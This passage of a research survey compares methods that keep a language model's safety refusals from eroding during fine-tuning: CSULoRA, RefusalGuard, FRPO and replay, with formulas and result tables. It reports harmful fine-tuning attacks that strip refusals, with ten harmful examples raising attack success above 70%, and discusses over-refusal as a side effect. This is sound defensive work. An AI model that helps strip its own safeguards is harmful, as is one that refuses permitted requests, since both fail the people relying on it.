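*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the threshold with a gradual reduction. It uses the strongest directions of V to find which inputs and outputs of each matrix changed most during alignment, then splits the adapter's update into four blocks. One block uses aligned directions for both input and output, two use them for only one, and the last uses them for neither.

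The first block stays unchanged. Each of the others is multiplied by

γ = 1 ÷ (1 + E_block/E_ref), with E_ref = E_aligned + 0.05 E_total

where E is the sum of the squared entries. Suppose the fully aligned block has an energy E of 20 and the others have 30, 10 and 40. Then E_ref is 20 + 5 = 25, and the three multipliers are about 0.45, 0.71 and 0.38. The largest block outside the alignment directions shrinks most, but it never disappears entirely. A final step compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

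The researchers trained two small chat models on 19,000 instructions with detailed constraints and 1,000 unsafe examples from BeaverTails, so the experiment does not test purely benign fine-tuning. They included the unsafe examples because the damage from benign data alone had been inconsistent across datasets and settings, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' results. IFEval again measures instruction following. RESTA, a rival method, adds a separately computed safety update to the fine-tuned model.

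| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: ASR | Llama 3.2 3B: IFEval | Gemma 3 4B: ASR | Gemma 3 4B: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.7 | 73.6 | 2.5 | 76.5 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6 | 83.0 | 48.9 | 84.4 |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 85.1 |
| RESTA | 5.2 | 66.5 | 6.5 | 63.6 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 85.8 |

CSULoRA removed the increase in attack success rate on both models. It kept about 60% of the improvement in instruction following on Llama and all of it on Gemma. SafeLoRA worked on Gemma but not on Llama, even though the threshold was 0.5 on both. This result and those of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado suggest that the default threshold is unreliable.

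Marchenko Breneur and colleagues did not compare CSULoRA with replay, and they did not test for over-refusal. Both of CSULoRA's attack success rates are below the original model's, so it might have made the models more cautious in general. They also counted refusals only by searching for phrases.

### Protecting internal directions with RefusalGuard

Instead of correcting the weights afterwards, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, restrict how fine-tuning can change the model's activations. The model's own weights stay frozen. Small trainable modules edit the activations at certain layers, changing h into h̃. Before training, the researchers find a few directions that control refusal in the aligned model. They then add a penalty to the task loss:

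L = L_task + λ ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

where P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions. If an edit changes the activation by (3, 4) and only the first coordinate concerns refusal, the penalty counts 3² = 9 and ignores the 4.

In their main test, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri fine-tuned aligned models on ten harmful examples. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Circuit breaking and RepBend are other methods that train a model's activations to prevent harmful answers.

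| Method | AdvBench ASR | JailbreakBench ASR | School mathematics | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.5 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 82.5 |
| Circuit breaking | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.0 | 80.0 |
| RepBend | 12.0 | 14.5 | 70.5 | 78.0 |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9 | 1.8 | 67.0 | 76.0 |

RefusalGuard had by far the lowest attack success rate (ASR) but also the lowest task scores. Results on Gemma-2 9B were similar. The ten examples raised LoRA's ASR above 70%, which is further evidence that low rank alone offers little protection against harmful data. Unrestricted editing of the activations also damaged the refusal directions quickly, so RefusalGuard's protection did not come from freezing the original weights.

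In the same results, RefusalGuard's harm scores are hard to reconcile with its high refusal rate. On AdvBench, 99.2% of its answers counted as refusals, yet 21% received the highest or nearly the highest harm score. An answer that only refuses should not score that high, so one of the two measures may be faulty, or some answers may have refused first and then helped with the request.

The method may also fail to protect refusals during benign fine-tuning, because its penalty covers activations only on the new training data. In the main test those data were harmful, so the penalty protected refusal directions on the kind of prompt that needed them. If a model is instead trained to summarise conversations, the penalty applies to conversations, and it would protect refusals only if the edits affect harmful prompts in much the same way. General replay has the same limitation.

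Even perfectly preserved directions might not be enough, since DER barely changed Mistral's refusal direction and the model still answered many harmful requests.

### Preparing the model before anyone fine-tunes it

All these methods work only if the person doing the fine-tuning applies them. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead change the original safety training so that refusals better survive later fine-tuning, even if the next developer takes no precautions. Their method, FRPO, modifies GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to each prompt and favours those with higher rewards.

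Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of the current model. FRPO considers every model within a certain KL divergence of the current one and maximises the reward of the worst of them. This turns out to be equivalent to maximising

−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)]

where r is the reward for an answer. A small λ gives more weight to bad answers, and a very large one gives back the ordinary average.

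For example, take a model that always earns a reward of 0.9, and another that earns 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.9. With λ = 0.2, the first still scores 0.9, but the second scores

−0.2 ln(0.9 × e⁻⁵ + 0.1) ≈ 0.45

FRPO therefore favors the consistent model. The second model already gives some bad answers, and a small shift in its probabilities could make them much more common.

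Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with FRPO and with GRPO, using the same 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on school mathematics. With λ = 0.2, the FRPO models kept higher refusal rates on HarmBench than the GRPO models. The advantage grew with distance from the original model, though GRPO had the higher safety reward very close to it. On Mistral, FRPO also did better across 48 combinations of learning rate, dataset, number of epochs, and adapter or full training.

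The FRPO models stayed safer without learning less. After the mathematics training, Mistral answered 56.2% of the problems correctly with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO.

In a separate experiment on ordinary ability, the researchers trained models in mathematics and then fine-tuned them on code. Mathematics accuracy fell from 73.0% to 42.3% with GRPO but only to 64.5% with the best FRPO setting, and code scores were almost the same for both. That FRPO setting used λ = 2, ten times the value used for safety, because the rewards varied about ten times as much.

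FRPO assumes that later fine-tuning stays fairly close to the original model. When the average KL divergence went above about 0.3 per token, the models' helpfulness collapsed, so a developer would probably reject such a run anyway. The main safety tests used very low learning rates, 0.000001 for Alpaca and 0.000006 for mathematics. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that low rates already limit the damage.

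### Requirements and costs

The attack success rates in these experiments come from different models, training data and harmful prompts, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A developer can still rule out methods whose requirements they can't meet.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better settings | Safety prompts for choosing the settings | Several training runs | One benign dataset at a time |
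| Weight averaging | A second copy of the weights | Some extra memory | One benign dataset at a time |
| SafeLoRA | Aligned and unaligned weights | Partial return of over-refusal on Llama; task scores unknown | Three benign tasks in sequence |
| CSULoRA | Aligned and unaligned weights | Some task performance on Llama; over-refusal unknown | Instructions with 5% unsafe data |
| RefusalGuard | Access to activations, and directions that control refusal | 6 to 10 points of task performance compared with LoRA | Ten harmful examples |
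| FRPO | Control of the original safety training | A changed reinforcement-learning stage | Benign fine-tuning after safety training |
| Replay | Safety examples and control of the fine-tuning | Extra training data and possible over-refusal | Mostly benign tasks, singly or in sequence |

Methods that store no old data still need some safety data. The developer needs harmful prompts to choose good settings, and normally also to find the refusal directions for RefusalGuard. FRPO uses 2,000 prompts and a reward model. These methods do avoid storing examples for every later round of fine-tuning.

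Someone who fine-tunes an open model can't apply FRPO afterwards, and can use SafeLoRA or CSULoRA only if the developer also released the unaligned weights. Anyone who controls the training can try a lower learning rate. It makes sense to do this before adding replay, and then to test replay at whichever learning rate worked better, since the two may work well together.

These experiments don't test situation (b), and some of the methods may suit it poorly. A model that has to start refusing personalised dosage questions must change its refusal behaviour, but RefusalGuard penalises changes along the refusal directions. Weight averaging could make the model slower to learn the new policy as well as slower to forget the old one. Replay can be more specific because the developer chooses the right answer for each stored prompt, including prompts for which the old and new policies require different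 answers.
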